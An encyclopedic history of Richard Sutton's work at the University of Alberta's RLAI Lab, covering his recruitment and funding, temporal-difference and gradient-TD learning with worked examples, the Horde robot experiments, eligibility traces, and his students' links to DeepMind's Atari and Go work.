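# Richard Sutton at the University of Alberta and the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence (RLAI) Lab

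## Sutton's recruitment and the founding of the lab, 2002 to 2006

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and one of the originators of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with learning by trial and error. He joined the university in August 2003, and the research program he started there became the Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Intelligence (RLAI) Lab. The lab does basic research on intelligence, mostly on how a machine can learn to predict what will happen to it and use those predictions to act well.

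Sutton came to reinforcement learning through psychology, in which he earned his first degree at Stanford University in 1978. He told Communications of the ACM that he found Harry Klopf's work in the library there and wrote to him, and that Klopf suggested graduate school at the University of Massachusetts. Andrew Barto was already working there on what he called, in the same interview, "a kind of a crazy idea," that neurons behave like hedonists, seeking pleasure and avoiding pain. Barto became Sutton's doctoral supervisor. He had no teaching duties for five years, and the project's senior investigators left the two of them alone.

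After his doctorate in 1984, Sutton spent nine years at GTE Laboratories in Waltham, Massachusetts, and three more at the university. He worked at AT&T Labs in Florham Park, New Jersey, from 1998 to 2002, according to *Dr Richard Sutton*, a profile by iCORE, the Alberta government's research fund for information technology. By then he had published the original paper on temporal-difference learning, "Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences" (1988), and had written the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (1998), with Barto. They dedicated the book to Klopf's memory.

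### Reinforcement learning and the TD update

Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In each situation, the learner acts, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new situation. Nobody shows it the right action. iCORE's example was an elevator system that adjusts to a busy new client on the sixth floor while it runs, whereas an ordinary system would need reprogramming. The learner's policy is the rule that picks an action for each situation, and learning means improving that rule.

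Delayed rewards make reinforcement learning hard. A backgammon player may make the decisive mistake on the tenth move and lose on the fortieth, with nothing in the result to identify the tenth move as the cause. Most of Sutton's work deals with this problem through a value function, a learned prediction of the total future reward to expect from each situation. If the predictions are good, a program can judge a move immediately by the position it leads to.

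The obvious way to learn such predictions is to wait for the final outcome and then correct every prediction made along the way. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does not wait. It improves a prediction by comparing it with a later prediction, on the reasoning that the later one rests on more information. If the position after a move looks better than the position before it did, the earlier estimate was probably too low. In its simplest form the rule is

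V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

Here S is the current situation and V(S) is the current prediction of future reward from it. S′ is the next situation, V(S′) is the prediction from there, and R is the reward received on the way. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. The TD error, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted next prediction, minus the old prediction. The step size α is the fraction of this error that each update corrects, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old prediction.

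Suppose a program estimates the value of its situation as 0.5. It acts, receives no reward, and reaches a situation whose value it estimates as 0.8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the TD error is 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22. With a step size of α = 0.1, the program adds 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022 to the value of the first situation, which becomes 0.522.

The program has learned something from that step, even though no reward arrived and the task is not over. If the same step recurs and the value of the second situation stays at 0.8, the error shrinks to 0.198 and the estimate moves closer to 0.72. Updates for any situation that leads to the first one now use 0.522 instead of 0.5. Over many repetitions, the effect of a reward spreads backwards in this way, one situation at a time. Early on, the program is correcting one guess with another, and only the actual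 rewards keep the guesses tied to real outcomes.

The rule can be used to predict quantities other than reward. A year after the move to Edmonton, Sutton and Tanner (2004) pointed out that the method works wherever a learner makes several predictions of the same event over time, and that value functions are one example. Much of the lab's early research built on this idea.

### From New Jersey to Edmonton

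AT&T created AT&T Labs after the company's breakup in 1995, drawing heavily on researchers from Bell Labs. Michael Kearns, who ran an AI and machine-learning group of about 15 people there from 1997 to 2001, later described it as widely regarded as the strongest in the world or close to it, universities included. AT&T's spending on research and development fell from $550 million in 1999 to $254 million in 2002, and in January 2002 the company let go about 200 scientists, nearly half the core research staff. The Star-Ledger's *Talent leak drains AT&T think tank* (2004) listed AI and machine learning among the groups that were "gone", "or nearly so".

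Sutton worked in the AI department. His biographies give 2002 as the year the job ended but don't describe how it ended, so he may have been among the 200 or among the many who left after them. He had melanoma. It was in remission in 2003 when he decided that he might as well try to get another job, as he recalled in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast. Jonathan Schaeffer, an Edmonton colleague who became dean of science, told the University of Alberta's magazine that Sutton's health had made hiring him a bit of a gamble.

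Alberta was trying to recruit scientists like Sutton. In 2000 the province had endowed the Alberta Ingenuity Fund, a science fund, with $500 million. In 2002 the fund chose its first two research centres from 26 initial proposals. One was for carbohydrate science, and the other was the Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning (AICML), now called the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Research Money's *Alberta begins long process of building province's future research strengths* put the machine learning centre's funding at $1.2 million in the first year and about $7 million over five. The fund made this commitment after falling markets had reduced its endowment to less than $430 million. Its president, William Bridger, said the program's main objective was to recruit outstanding scientists.

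Amii's *Machine Learning Excellence* (2022) names four professors already in Edmonton as the centre's "founding minds": Randy Goebel, Russ Greiner, Robert Holte and Schaeffer. In October 2002, Greiner's notice *Alberta Ingenuity Centre for Machine Learning* advertised for staff at "essentially EVERY level", from graduate students to endowed chairs. The centre's first subjects were bioinformatics and computer games, and the notice did not mention reinforcement learning.

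The university was, however, unusually strong in games, which suit reinforcement learning because the result comes long after the moves that decided it. Schaeffer had led the development of the checkers program Chinook, and Martin Müller and Michael Buro worked in the same department. So did Michael Bowling, whose interests ranged from games to robotics, and Dale Schuurmans, a specialist in probabilistic machine learning. In "Edmonton's Artificial Intelligence Revolution", Bowling later told *Business in Edmonton* that the "critical, distinct moment" for AI in the city was the provincial funding of 2002. That places the turning point a year before Sutton arrived, and Bowling had no obvious reason to play down Sutton's role.

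iCORE paid for Sutton's chair. Its grant was $600,000 a year for five years, or $3 million. The university added approximately $540,000 a year, or $2.7 million, toward a total budget of $6.75 million. iCORE called its own share roughly half (it works out at 44 percent), and the two contributions together leave about $1 million to come from elsewhere. The province publicised the appointment on 7 November 2003, three months after Sutton had started, in Government of Alberta's *Alberta universities taking the lead in information science* (2003), alongside a chair in quantum information at the University of Calgary.

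### Why he went

Sutton told Edmonton Global that he moved to Alberta for "the people, the position and the politics". He explained these reasons more fully in a 2019 interview with Craig Smith, which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Richard Sutton* summarises. The position was a tenured professorship, and the people were the researchers the university was then hiring. The politics were those of the United States after the invasion of Iraq, which he disliked enough to want to leave. Edmonton Global adds that most American interest in AI was military, and that military work did not interest him.

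The versions of Sutton's account that have dates come from sixteen years or more after the event, and they differ in emphasis. *Edmonton AI guru Rich Sutton has lost his DeepMind but not his ambition* (Kennedy-Glans, 2023) says that politics "cinched" the decision. The invasion of Iraq began in March 2003, so it can help explain why he chose Canada but not why his AT&T job ended. His distance from military money also did not extend to everything his team did. By 2006, a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to three American universities was paying for a visiting researcher, Mark Ring, to take part in the Edmonton program. The sum was small, about $36,000 a year.

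A fourth explanation is that 2003 was an "AI winter", a period when money and jobs in the field dried up. Sutton used the phrase on the Sequoia podcast, and The Canadian Encyclopedia and Kennedy-Glans both offer it as background to the move. It looks too strong as a description of the whole field in the United States. In October 2005 Kevin Coughlin, a reporter at The Star-Ledger, asked Kearns, who had by then moved to the University of Pennsylvania, about the state of AI. Kearns replied that it was "thriving". Funding was tight across computer science, he wrote, but AI was getting at least its fair share. Industrial research in New Jersey had collapsed, however, and the talent had moved to universities around the country. The newspaper's reporting from 2004 fits this: Princeton had hired at least two AT&T Labs scientists, and Michael Littman, another veteran of the labs who later collaborated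 with Sutton, had a post at Rutgers.

Kearns was only one observer, writing about AI in general two years after Sutton's move. Reinforcement learning may well have fared worse than the rest of the field, and Kennedy-Glans makes the narrower claim that money had become scarce for researchers with ideas like Sutton's. Kirk Rockwell, Amii's chief operating officer, recalled to Edmonton Global that very few people in 2002 considered machine learning important, though Amii has an interest in being seen as early. The safest reading is that Sutton lost a rare kind of job, long-range research at a rich company, and that Alberta offered something close to it, with five years of funding and a free choice of problems. Other machine-learning researchers from the same building found university posts without leaving the country.

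### The first three years

Accounts of the lab's origins differ slightly in wording from the early documents. According to Amii's history, Sutton launched the RLAI Lab after his recruitment in 2003, and The Canadian Encyclopedia credits him with founding it. iCORE's profile, written around the time of the appointment, describes a research program with Sutton as its director. Three years later, in *iCORE Annual Report 2006*, Sutton (2006) still called RLAI a "research program" and a "project", and listed himself as team leader and one of three principal investigators, with Bowling and Schuurmans. It is fair to call Sutton the founder, since the chair, the grant and the research agenda were his. But there was no separate act of founding a lab, and he had partners early on, including Schuurmans, who was part of the plan before there was a team.

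iCORE expected a team of 18: a director, Schuurmans, two associated faculty members, ten graduate students, two postdoctoral fellows and two programmers or technicians. By March 2006 Sutton reported about 40 people, including 24 graduate students. His staff list includes six postdoctoral fellows, some of whom were already leaving for Google or Australia's national computing institute. A year later Sutton (2007), in *iCORE Annual Report 2007*, put the team at about 50, including 31 graduate students.

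The raw comparison overstates the growth of Sutton's own group. Of the 24 students, he supervised or co-supervised ten, the same number as in the plan. Another six, all supervised or co-supervised by Schuurmans, were doctoral students at the University of Waterloo, in Ontario. The program counted 39 papers for the year, on subjects ranging from poker to sentence parsing, and Sutton's name is on four of those listed. RLAI in 2006 combined three professors' groups, with some overlap. For example, Sutton and Müller jointly supervised David Silver, a doctoral student working on reinforcement learning in the board game Go.

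By then AICML had become the program's larger source of cash, contributing about $800,000 in the year to March 2006, compared with iCORE's $600,000 a year. AICML's money paid for programmers, robot hardware, visitors, students and the renovation of a robot laboratory. The program also contributed people to AICML, which had grown from four principal investigators to seven by adding Sutton, Bowling and Schuurmans.

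The program's most important hire of the period was Csaba Szepesvári of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, who agreed to join as an assistant professor from September 2006 after what Sutton called a long search. He had visited the program that year. Sutton described him as one of the foremost young theorists in reinforcement learning, and he became the fourth principal investigator.

In his proposal to iCORE, Sutton had named four areas of work. The first was predictive state representations. Standard theory assumes that the learner knows what situation it is in, but a robot has only a stream of sensor readings and must build its own summary of them. Predictive state representations build that summary from predictions about future readings. The second area was temporal abstraction, the ability to reason about courses of action that last many steps, such as crossing a room, and not only about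 the next motor movement. The third was function approximation. No machine can store a separate number for every situation it might meet, so it must compute its predictions from a limited set of shared, adjustable weights. In 2006 Sutton considered the behaviour of this technique not fully understood in either theory or practice.

The fourth area was robotics. The team set up its robot laboratory in the program's second year and bought a robot version of the two-wheeled Segway scooter. A graduate class then tried to make the robot find a hidden outdoor cache using the cache's GPS coordinates. The robot could travel up to 200 metres and locate a visual target. The Edmonton Journal put the story on its front page on 14 December 2005. Sutton's annual report describes the result as a successful demonstration in one passage and as "not entirely successful" in another.

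By Sutton's own account, however, the main effort went into how a machine should represent what it knows. AI systems of the time typically stored facts that people had typed in and had to keep correcting. Sutton wanted to express each piece of knowledge in terms of the machine's sensors and motors, so that the machine could check it against what happened next. For example, a robot's knowledge that the way ahead is clear would be a prediction that driving forward will not set off its bump sensor. The robot can test this prediction by driving forward and, if it is wrong, correct it without human help.

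## Research on prediction, 2004 to 2017

The lab spent more than a decade on Sutton's idea that a machine can store what it knows as predictions and check them against its own sensor readings. This required a precise way to write the predictions down and a learning method that could correct many of them at once from whatever the machine was doing.

Its first attempt was the temporal-difference network, or TD network, which Sutton and Tanner described in their 2004 paper. Some predictions in a TD network are about sensor readings, and others are about what another prediction will be one step later. For example, one prediction might be whether a robot will hit something if it steps forward, and a second might be what the first will be after the robot turns right. Together they predict whether the robot will hit something if it turns right and then steps forward. In his 2006 report, Sutton saw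 the main advance as putting the question each prediction answers into machine-readable form. Previously, only the human designer knew what a learned number predicted.

The lab then extended TD networks to courses of action that last many steps, and Sutton reported in 2007 that the extension was complete. Learning these predictions was harder. The lab had found that earlier methods were sound only if the robot chose its actions without using its sensors, which a useful robot would rarely do. The lab fixed this flaw, but a more general problem remained.

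### Why off-policy learning was unstable

Off-policy learning means learning about one way of behaving (the target policy) while behaving in another. Sutton (2011), in *iCORE Annual Report 2011*, gave the example of someone who starts driving to work, remembers that it is a holiday and turns back, but still learns from the incomplete trip. A robot needs this ability to learn about a thousand ways of behaving, because it can behave in only one way at a time.

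TD learning can fail badly here if it is combined with function approximation. Suppose that two situations, A and B, share a single weight w. The prediction for A is w and the prediction for B is 2w. No reward ever arrives, so the correct answer is w = 0. When the learner moves from A to B, the TD error is

0 + γ(2w) − w = (2γ − 1)w

The update adds α times this error to w, which multiplies w by 1 + α(2γ − 1). With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the factor is 1.08. If w starts at 1, it reaches about 2.2 after ten updates and about 2,200 after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. Each update raises A's prediction to bring it closer to B's, but it also raises B's prediction by twice as much.

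On-policy learning would avoid this problem. Suppose that the task ends after B. The TD error there is 0 − 2w, and since B's prediction depends twice as strongly on w as A's does, the update reduces w by 4αw, or 40 percent. A visit to A followed by a visit to B multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6, or about 0.65, so w shrinks towards 0. In off-policy learning, however, the learner may always do something in B that the target policy would never do. Its experience there then provides no information about the target policy, so only the move from A to B updates w.

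The stable methods available in 2006 reweighted experience by how much more likely the robot's actions were under the target policy than under the policy it was following. Sutton described them as very slow to learn.

### Gradient-TD learning

In 2008 Sutton, Szepesvári and Hamid Maei, a doctoral student, introduced a family of methods called gradient-TD. They started from the fact that TD learning is not true gradient descent. Gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces a chosen measure of error. TD learning adjusts the weights to move the earlier prediction towards the later one, but doesn't account for how the same adjustment changes the later one. In the example, raising w by 1 raises A's prediction by 1 and the discounted prediction for B by 1.8.

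An obvious quantity to minimise is the Bellman error, the average TD error in each situation, squared and averaged over situations. But shared weights usually cannot bring it to zero everywhere. Estimating its slope also takes two independent samples of what follows the same situation, and a robot gets only one. The algorithms of 2009 therefore minimise the projected Bellman error, which counts only the part of the error that the learner's features can express. Elelimy, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces*, use a general form of it:

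PBE(w) = max over h of Σ d(s) [2δ(s)h(s) − h(s)²]

Here d(s) is how often situation s occurs, δ(s) is the average TD error from it, and h(s) is an estimate of that average. For each situation, the bracket is largest when h(s) equals δ(s), where it equals δ(s)². If h could be any function, the formula would give the whole Bellman error. Gradient-TD computes h with a second set of weights, using the same features as the predictions, so the formula leaves out errors that those features cannot represent. These weights also solve the sampling problem, because they build up an estimate of the average error over many visits.

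The algorithm that worked best in practice was TDC, short for TD with corrections. On each step it computes

δ = R + γ(w·x′) − w·x

w ← w + α[δx − γ(u·x)x′]

u ← u + β[δ − u·x]x

The lists x and x′ hold the features of the current and next situations. The prediction, w·x, is the sum of each feature times its weight. The second set of weights, u, has its own step size, β, and u·x is the estimate h. The term δx is the ordinary TD update, and the term after it corrects for the movement of the later prediction. With off-policy data, the program also scales each update by how much more likely the action was under the target policy than under the policy that chose it.

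In the two-state example, x is 1 and x′ is 2. Once u matches the TD error of 0.8w, the bracket in the second line equals 0.8w − 0.9 × 0.8w × 2 = −0.64w. With α = 0.1, each update then multiplies w by 0.936, so w shrinks towards 0, the correct value. While u is still close to 0, w grows as before, so the second set of weights, u, has to learn fast enough to track the TD error.

The method converges because, with linear function approximation, the projected Bellman error is a bowl-shaped function of w. Small steps that go downhill on average end at the bottom. Ordinary TD learning reaches the same solution when it is stable.

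The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of features, because each line of the algorithm only goes through the lists x, x′, w and u. Least-squares methods need less data, but they store an entry for every pair of features, or about 37 million entries for a robot with 6,065 features.

The version from 2008 minimised a slightly different quantity and was "too slow for practical use", as Sutton (2009) wrote in *iCORE Annual Report 2009*. He reported that TDC and a sister algorithm, GTD2, were stable on every test, including 5×5 Go and problems on which ordinary TD learning fails. Where ordinary TD was stable, they learned at a similar rate. Sutton thought the lab might have solved one of the field's most important open problems, but he wanted more experiments before calling it closed. In a 2011 report he called the problem resolved, but he also mentioned "some evidence" that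 gradient-TD was less efficient than classical methods on problems where those already worked.

These convergence results were for linear predictions. In *iCORE Annual Report 2010*, Sutton (2010) announced a proof for nonlinear function approximation, which includes neural networks, and expected TD learning with such functions to become nearly as straightforward as ordinary supervised learning. But the nonlinear method needed second-order information (how the slopes themselves change), and deep reinforcement learning, which predicts with many-layered neural networks, mostly achieved stability in other ways.

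Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that most deep methods still use the uncorrected TD update. Many draw random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and some hold the later prediction fixed for a while as a target. These techniques have usually been good enough in practice, but neither removes the cause of the instability. In the two-state example, a program that held B's prediction fixed until A's caught up would multiply w by 1.8 every time it refreshed the target.

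Emphatic TD, a later method from the lab, needs only one set of weights. It scales each TD update without changing its direction, giving more emphasis to situations on which the target policy's other predictions depend. Its drawback is that the emphasis can build up over a run of steps and vary wildly. *On Convergence of some Gradient-based Temporal-Differences Algorithms for Off-Policy Learning* (2017) cites two papers on the method's convergence.

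### General value functions and Horde

Once a stable learning method was available, the lab replaced TD networks with a simpler format, the general value function. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) defined it by three main choices. The policy is the behavior the prediction is about. The predicted signal takes the place of reward and can be any number available to the robot. The termination rule gives the probability that the prediction's time window closes when the robot reaches a given situation. An optional fourth choice is a final value to add when the window closes.

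A value function is then a precise question: if the robot followed this policy, how much of this signal would it accumulate before termination? The learned approximation is the answer, and it is accurate to the extent that it matches what would happen. For example, the question might be how long a robot has before it hits an obstacle. The policy is "always drive forward", the signal is 1 on every step, and termination occurs when the front proximity sensor passes a threshold, so the total is the number of steps left. The robot does not actually have to stop at termination, so many questions with different termination conditions can run in parallel.

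Horde is an architecture of many small learners, called demons, which have one general value function each and all learn from the same stream of experience. The lab tested it on the Critterbot, a comma-shaped robot that it had built with an unusually large number of sensors and with motors that could survive hours of driving into walls. One demon learned to predict the time to an obstacle. Another learned to predict how long the wheels would take to stop, and it adjusted its predictions when the experimenters lifted the robot off the carpet and later put it on a wooden floor.

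A third experiment tested off-policy learning. For 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each, or nearly three hours, the robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random. Meanwhile, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading. When the experimenters handed control to each demon in turn, all eight performed close to the best possible. A single demon that practised its own policy needed about 25,000 steps to do about as well, so eight learning one after another would have needed about 200,000. In the last experiment, the robot wandered at random for eight and a half hours, and a demon learned from the recorded data to turn the robot towards a light and drive straight to it.

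Sutton and colleagues had also run Horde with thousands of demons in real time on laptops, showing that the computation is manageable. Their evidence that the demons learn something useful off-policy is from the eight sensor-maximising demons and the light-seeker. They called it "an important limitation" that they had made only suggestive comments about how a robot could use such knowledge.

### Nexting and the prosthetic arm

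Psychologists use the word "nexting" for the constant small predictions that people and animals make about what they will sense next, such as the next note of a melody. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, gave the Critterbot a version of this ability. The robot followed the walls of a pen about two metres square, passing a bright lamp on each circuit, and updated 2,160 predictions ten times a second. It predicted its 53 sensor readings and 487 of the features that the program computed from those readings, each at four time scales.

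A prediction with discount γ extends roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875 gave horizons of 1, 5, 20 and 80 steps, or 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds. All the predictions shared one set of 6,065 features and the same learning settings. A laptop finished each round in 55 milliseconds, well within the 100 available, and most of the learning was complete within 30 minutes. The prediction for one light sensor rose several seconds before the robot reached the lamp. By the end of the run, its error was nearly as low as that of the best fixed weights, which the researchers computed afterwards from the full recording.

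Modayil, White and colleagues (2012), in *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, added that all 2,160 predictions beat the best constant guess, with no tuning for individual sensors. A constant guess is a weak baseline, but beating it is harder without such tuning. On the light sensor, TD learning also beat a model that used the sensor's last 300 readings.

The nexting experiments needed only ordinary TD learning, because the robot was predicting the results of the policy it was following. In the abstract of a 2011 NeurIPS talk, *Learning About Sensorimotor Data*, Sutton nevertheless called gradient-TD "a key breakthrough" on the way to thousands of predictions updated ten times a second. The claim is fair for off-policy predictions, because the lab went on to learn value functions for a thousand policies at once on a physical robot. But the nexting experiments, the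 best-known demonstration, are evidence for the speed of TD learning in general.

Until 2014 these thousands of predictions had no effect on what the robots did, according to Sutton (2014) in *AITF Annual Report 2014*, written for the provincial agency that had taken over iCORE. That year the lab connected a small camera to a Create, a research version of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The robot used gradient-TD to learn to predict, about half a second ahead, when its bumper would hit a wall. The researchers had programmed it to turn whenever the prediction passed a threshold, and after a few collisions it was turning in time to avoid the wall. It eventually did the same in a "pen" made of the legs of visiting students.

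The lab applied its prediction research to prosthetic arms. People who control an arm with signals from their muscles often have to switch manually between joints, and predicting which joint they will want next could save them effort. The lab started with a robot arm for training new amputees and later bought a Modular Prosthetic Limb for $700,000. *AITF Annual Report 2016* (Sutton, 2016) describes this limb learning 18,000 predictions and adapting them in real time, including while Patrick Pilarski, who led the prosthetics work, shook its hand. The report gives no accuracy figures for these predictions and no evidence that they made the arm easier to use.

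It's also unclear how far such predictions go towards general knowledge. A forecast that a pressure reading will rise in half a second is much simpler than the concept of a cup. The Horde paper proposed building concepts in layers. One demon would learn "near an obstacle" as the chance of a bump within a few seconds of random movement, and another would predict whether following a wall would lead the robot near one. The lab had started a project on abstract predictive knowledge in 2007, but in 2016 Sutton still listed knowledge that was "significantly abstract" among the objectives for the following year. The lab had shown that a robot can learn thousands of predictions, but how to choose the right ones and combine them into concepts was still an open problem.

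### Eligibility traces

Making thousands of predictions at a high rate creates a memory problem. Van Hasselt and Sutton (2015), in *Learning to Predict Independent of Span*, defined a prediction's span as the number of steps between making it and learning the outcome. A daily prediction of where a stock index will be in 30 days has a span of 30, and the same prediction made hourly has a span of 30 × 24 = 720. The obvious method has to store the features used for all 720 predictions until their outcomes arrive. A robot that computes a million features every hundredth of a second would need about 35 terabytes to store them for predictions one day ahead.

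An eligibility trace avoids this storage. It is a fading record, with one number per feature, of which features were recently active. When a TD error occurs, the program corrects every weight in proportion to its trace:

e ← γλe + x

w ← w + αδe

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how fast the trace fades. In the nexting experiments λ was 0.9, so for the 8-second predictions the trace kept about 89 percent of its strength at each step. A feature that was active one second earlier received about 31 percent of the correction.

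Researchers had regarded traces as a part of TD learning. van Hasselt and Sutton showed that they are useful even without it, in the plain case where a learner waits for a final outcome Z and then corrects all its earlier predictions. Each correction has the form w ← w + αx(Z − w·x). If Z is left as an unknown, all the corrections together reduce to w = a + Ze, where a and e are lists that the program can update as it goes along. The list a holds what remains of the original weights, and e is a new kind of trace, the dutch trace:

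e ← e + αx(1 − x·e)

With a single feature that is always 1, a weight that starts at 0, and α = 0.1, e goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271 over three steps. If the outcome is then 10, the weight becomes 2.71. Storing all three predictions and correcting them one by one gives the same result, with the weight moving to 1, 1.9 and finally 2.71. For the robot with a million features, the two lists take 8 megabytes whether the span is a second or a day. The total computation does not fall, but it is spread evenly over time instead of concentrated at the end.

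The dutch trace came from earlier work on true online TD(λ), which Harm van Seijen, a postdoctoral fellow, developed with Sutton. In theory, TD(λ) moves each prediction towards a blend of later rewards and later predictions, which a program can compute only by waiting. The older traces matched this method exactly only if the weights stayed fixed until the end of an episode. In practice, programs change the weights on every step, which made the match approximate. True online TD(λ) made it exact for linear predictions. In 2016 Sutton said that for neural networks, replacing waiting with traces seemed possible only "to a limited extent". On two standard test problems with small networks, a method that delayed its updates by a fixed number of steps did better than traces.

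### Traces and gradient-TD in deep networks

In 2025 Elelimy and colleagues at the University of Alberta brought both ideas into deep learning, combining gradient-TD and traces with neural networks. They used a newer formulation that does not need second-order information. They added the correction to PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested it on simulated walking and running robots. The corrected version clearly beat ordinary PPO on two of four tasks and roughly tied on the others. They tuned it for these tasks but ran PPO with its default settings, so part of the gain may come from tuning. A second algorithm, QRC(λ), updates on every step without a replay buffer. It beat two similar methods, both without the correction, on all five games in a set of simplified Atari games. The researchers have not yet proved that the best-performing version of their update converges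 with neural networks.

A year later, Elelimy and White found a reason why traces had worked poorly in deep networks. Modern training methods give each weight its own step size and keep changing it. The two proved that this step size has to go inside the trace, and that Adam, one of the most common methods, cannot do this correctly because its step sizes depend on errors that have not happened yet. Their replacement sets each step size by how strongly the weight affects the prediction. With it, agents that used traces and no replay buffer matched or beat PPO on most of seven simulated robot tasks. On the simplified Atari games, they did better than DQN, which uses a replay buffer, on one game, about the same on two and worse on two.

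The same experiments weaken the case for gradient-TD. With the new step sizes, plain TD matched or outperformed gradient-TD on all seven robot tasks and did about equally well on the games. This suggests that some of gradient-TD's advantage reported in 2025 came from compensating for poor step sizes. But the simulated robots were learning about the policy they were following, so those tasks did not test the off-policy setting for which Sutton, Szepesvári and Maei had designed gradient-TD.

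## Students, shared tools and Edmonton's reputation, 2005 to 2026

Edmonton's reputation for reinforcement learning comes more from software that other researchers adopted and graduates who joined DeepMind than from these prediction methods. DeepMind is a London company, part of Google since 2014, whose programs learned to play Atari games and Go. Sutton's lab contributed both software and graduates, but its share is hard to determine because the name RLAI covered the groups of several professors.

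### RL-Glue and the Atari games

In a reinforcement learning experiment, a learning agent exchanges actions and rewards at every step with an environment that supplies the task. If two research groups program this exchange differently, neither can run its agent on the other's task without rewriting code. RL-Glue, which Sutton's team had ready by late 2005, standardized the exchange so that an agent written in one programming language could run on a task written in another. Two of Sutton's master's students, Adam White and Mark Lee, worked on it.

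Reinforcement learning researchers held their first benchmarking event at NeurIPS in December 2005. Sutton reported the following spring that participants from over 30 countries had run their programs with RL-Glue. Researchers at the event also agreed that Alberta should host a shared library of code, and the organisers of the first reinforcement learning competition, in 2006, chose RL-Glue too. Sutton called the software a "de-facto standard" in one passage of his report and wrote in another that it "appears to be becoming" one. The weaker claim is easier to accept for such new software, and the lab was also planning to enter the competition.

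The Atari project had more lasting consequences. Programs could already play single games such as chess and backgammon superbly, but researchers had no agreed way to measure general ability. In his 2011 report, Sutton described measuring it with games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and early 1980s. Because there were many games, designed to interest people, a researcher could not easily build a method around the quirks of one task.

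The team tuned its programs on four games, then tested them on 50 chosen at random. The reinforcement learning programs, which learned from features of the screen and the console's memory, improved significantly on most of the games. Other programs tried out actions in advance on a software copy of the console, and a few of these reached human level.

RBC Borealis, a bank's AI research institute, associates the Atari work with Michael Bowling's lab, while Sutton wrote in 2016 that it came from the RLAI project. Both descriptions can be right, since Bowling was one of the project's principal investigators, but the Atari environment was not a product of Sutton's own group.

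### Sutton's students and his colleagues' students

David Silver, the best known of Sutton's Alberta students, completed his doctorate in 2009 with a thesis on reinforcement learning and search in computer Go. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *David Silver* lists Sutton and Martin Müller as his advisers. Hamid Maei completed his doctorate in 2011 with the thesis *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms*, which set out the gradient-TD methods. Chess Programming Wiki's *Hamid Reza Maei* lists Sutton as his adviser.

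Rupam Mahmood finished his thesis under Sutton in 2017. According to its preface, Mahmood helped formulate the expected update of the emphatic TD algorithm and ran the experiments, and Sutton used the formulation to prove that the method was stable (Mahmood, 2017). Abhishek Naik later wrote his doctoral thesis under Sutton on systems that keep learning throughout their lifetimes.

White finished his master's degree under Sutton in 2006 and stayed for a doctorate, which he completed in 2015 with a thesis on a predictive approach to knowledge. Brian Tanner, another of Sutton's master's students, worked on TD networks. He left his doctorate unfinished and moved home to Winnipeg to run a fire-safety company. In 2012 Silver called to ask if he wanted a job at DeepMind, and Tanner said no, as Hemmadi recounts in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta* (2025).

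Other students had more than one supervisor. For example, Sutton and Bowling jointly supervised the master's students Alborz Geramifard and James Neufeld. Sutton supervised Anna Koop's master's work and Bowling supervised her doctoral research, according to *The New Intelligence*, a feature in the student newspaper The Gateway.

No complete list of Sutton's students seems to exist. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Richard Stuart Sutton* lists only three doctoral students, Silver, Mahmood and Doina Precup, and leaves out Maei. Precup earned her doctorate at the University of Massachusetts in 2000, not in Edmonton, though she later worked with the lab from McGill University. Amii's *Richard S. Sutton* credits him with supervising almost 60 "early-career researchers", a category that is not limited to doctoral students or to Alberta.

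Many RLAI alumni trained mainly with Sutton's colleagues. Bowling supervised Nolan Bard and Michael Johanson as master's students, and both stayed in the program for doctorates on playing against other agents. The University of Alberta's *Research group* lists Yuhong Guo, now a professor at Carleton University, among Dale Schuurmans's doctoral graduates.

### The Atari and Go papers

In 2016 Sutton reported that four RLAI alumni had co-written DeepMind's Atari paper, which *Nature* had published in February 2015. Two of them, Silver and Volodymyr Mnih, were among its three main authors. Sutton also wrote that DeepMind's Go paper of January 2016 had two main authors, Silver and Aja Huang, who had both trained at the University of Alberta. In March 2016 AlphaGo, the program described in that paper, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

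Of the three people Sutton named, only Silver was clearly his student. Huang had been a postdoctoral fellow with Müller, an associated member of the program. Mnih earned a master's degree at Alberta and then a doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Sutton counted Mnih as an alumnus but did not name his Alberta supervisor.

The author list is good evidence that Alberta trained people for this work when few other places did. Marc Bellemare, who came from Montreal in 2007 for a doctorate and joined DeepMind's Atari project in 2013, told Hemmadi that people then knew reinforcement learning as "the discipline that doesn't work". A young company had few places to find specialists in it, and Edmonton produced more graduates than the local economy could employ.

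The authorship is weaker evidence that the lab's research produced the results. Mnih's team combined reinforcement learning with the kind of neural network he had studied in Toronto. Their program learned from one-step updates and a replay buffer, so it drew on the older form of TD learning rather than on gradient-TD or Horde. Alberta's clearest contribution to the method was the set of games they tested it on.

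The connection is more direct for Go, because Silver worked on the game for his doctorate. He did so in the same department as Müller, whose program Fuego won a full-board tournament in 2010. Silver started working on computer Go there, but AlphaGo was a DeepMind system, built by a team with far more computing power than a university group had. Brown overstates the connection in *Rich Sutton honoured by world’s oldest national scientific institution for pioneering contributions* by calling AlphaGo the program that Silver started as a doctoral student.

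### Size and funding

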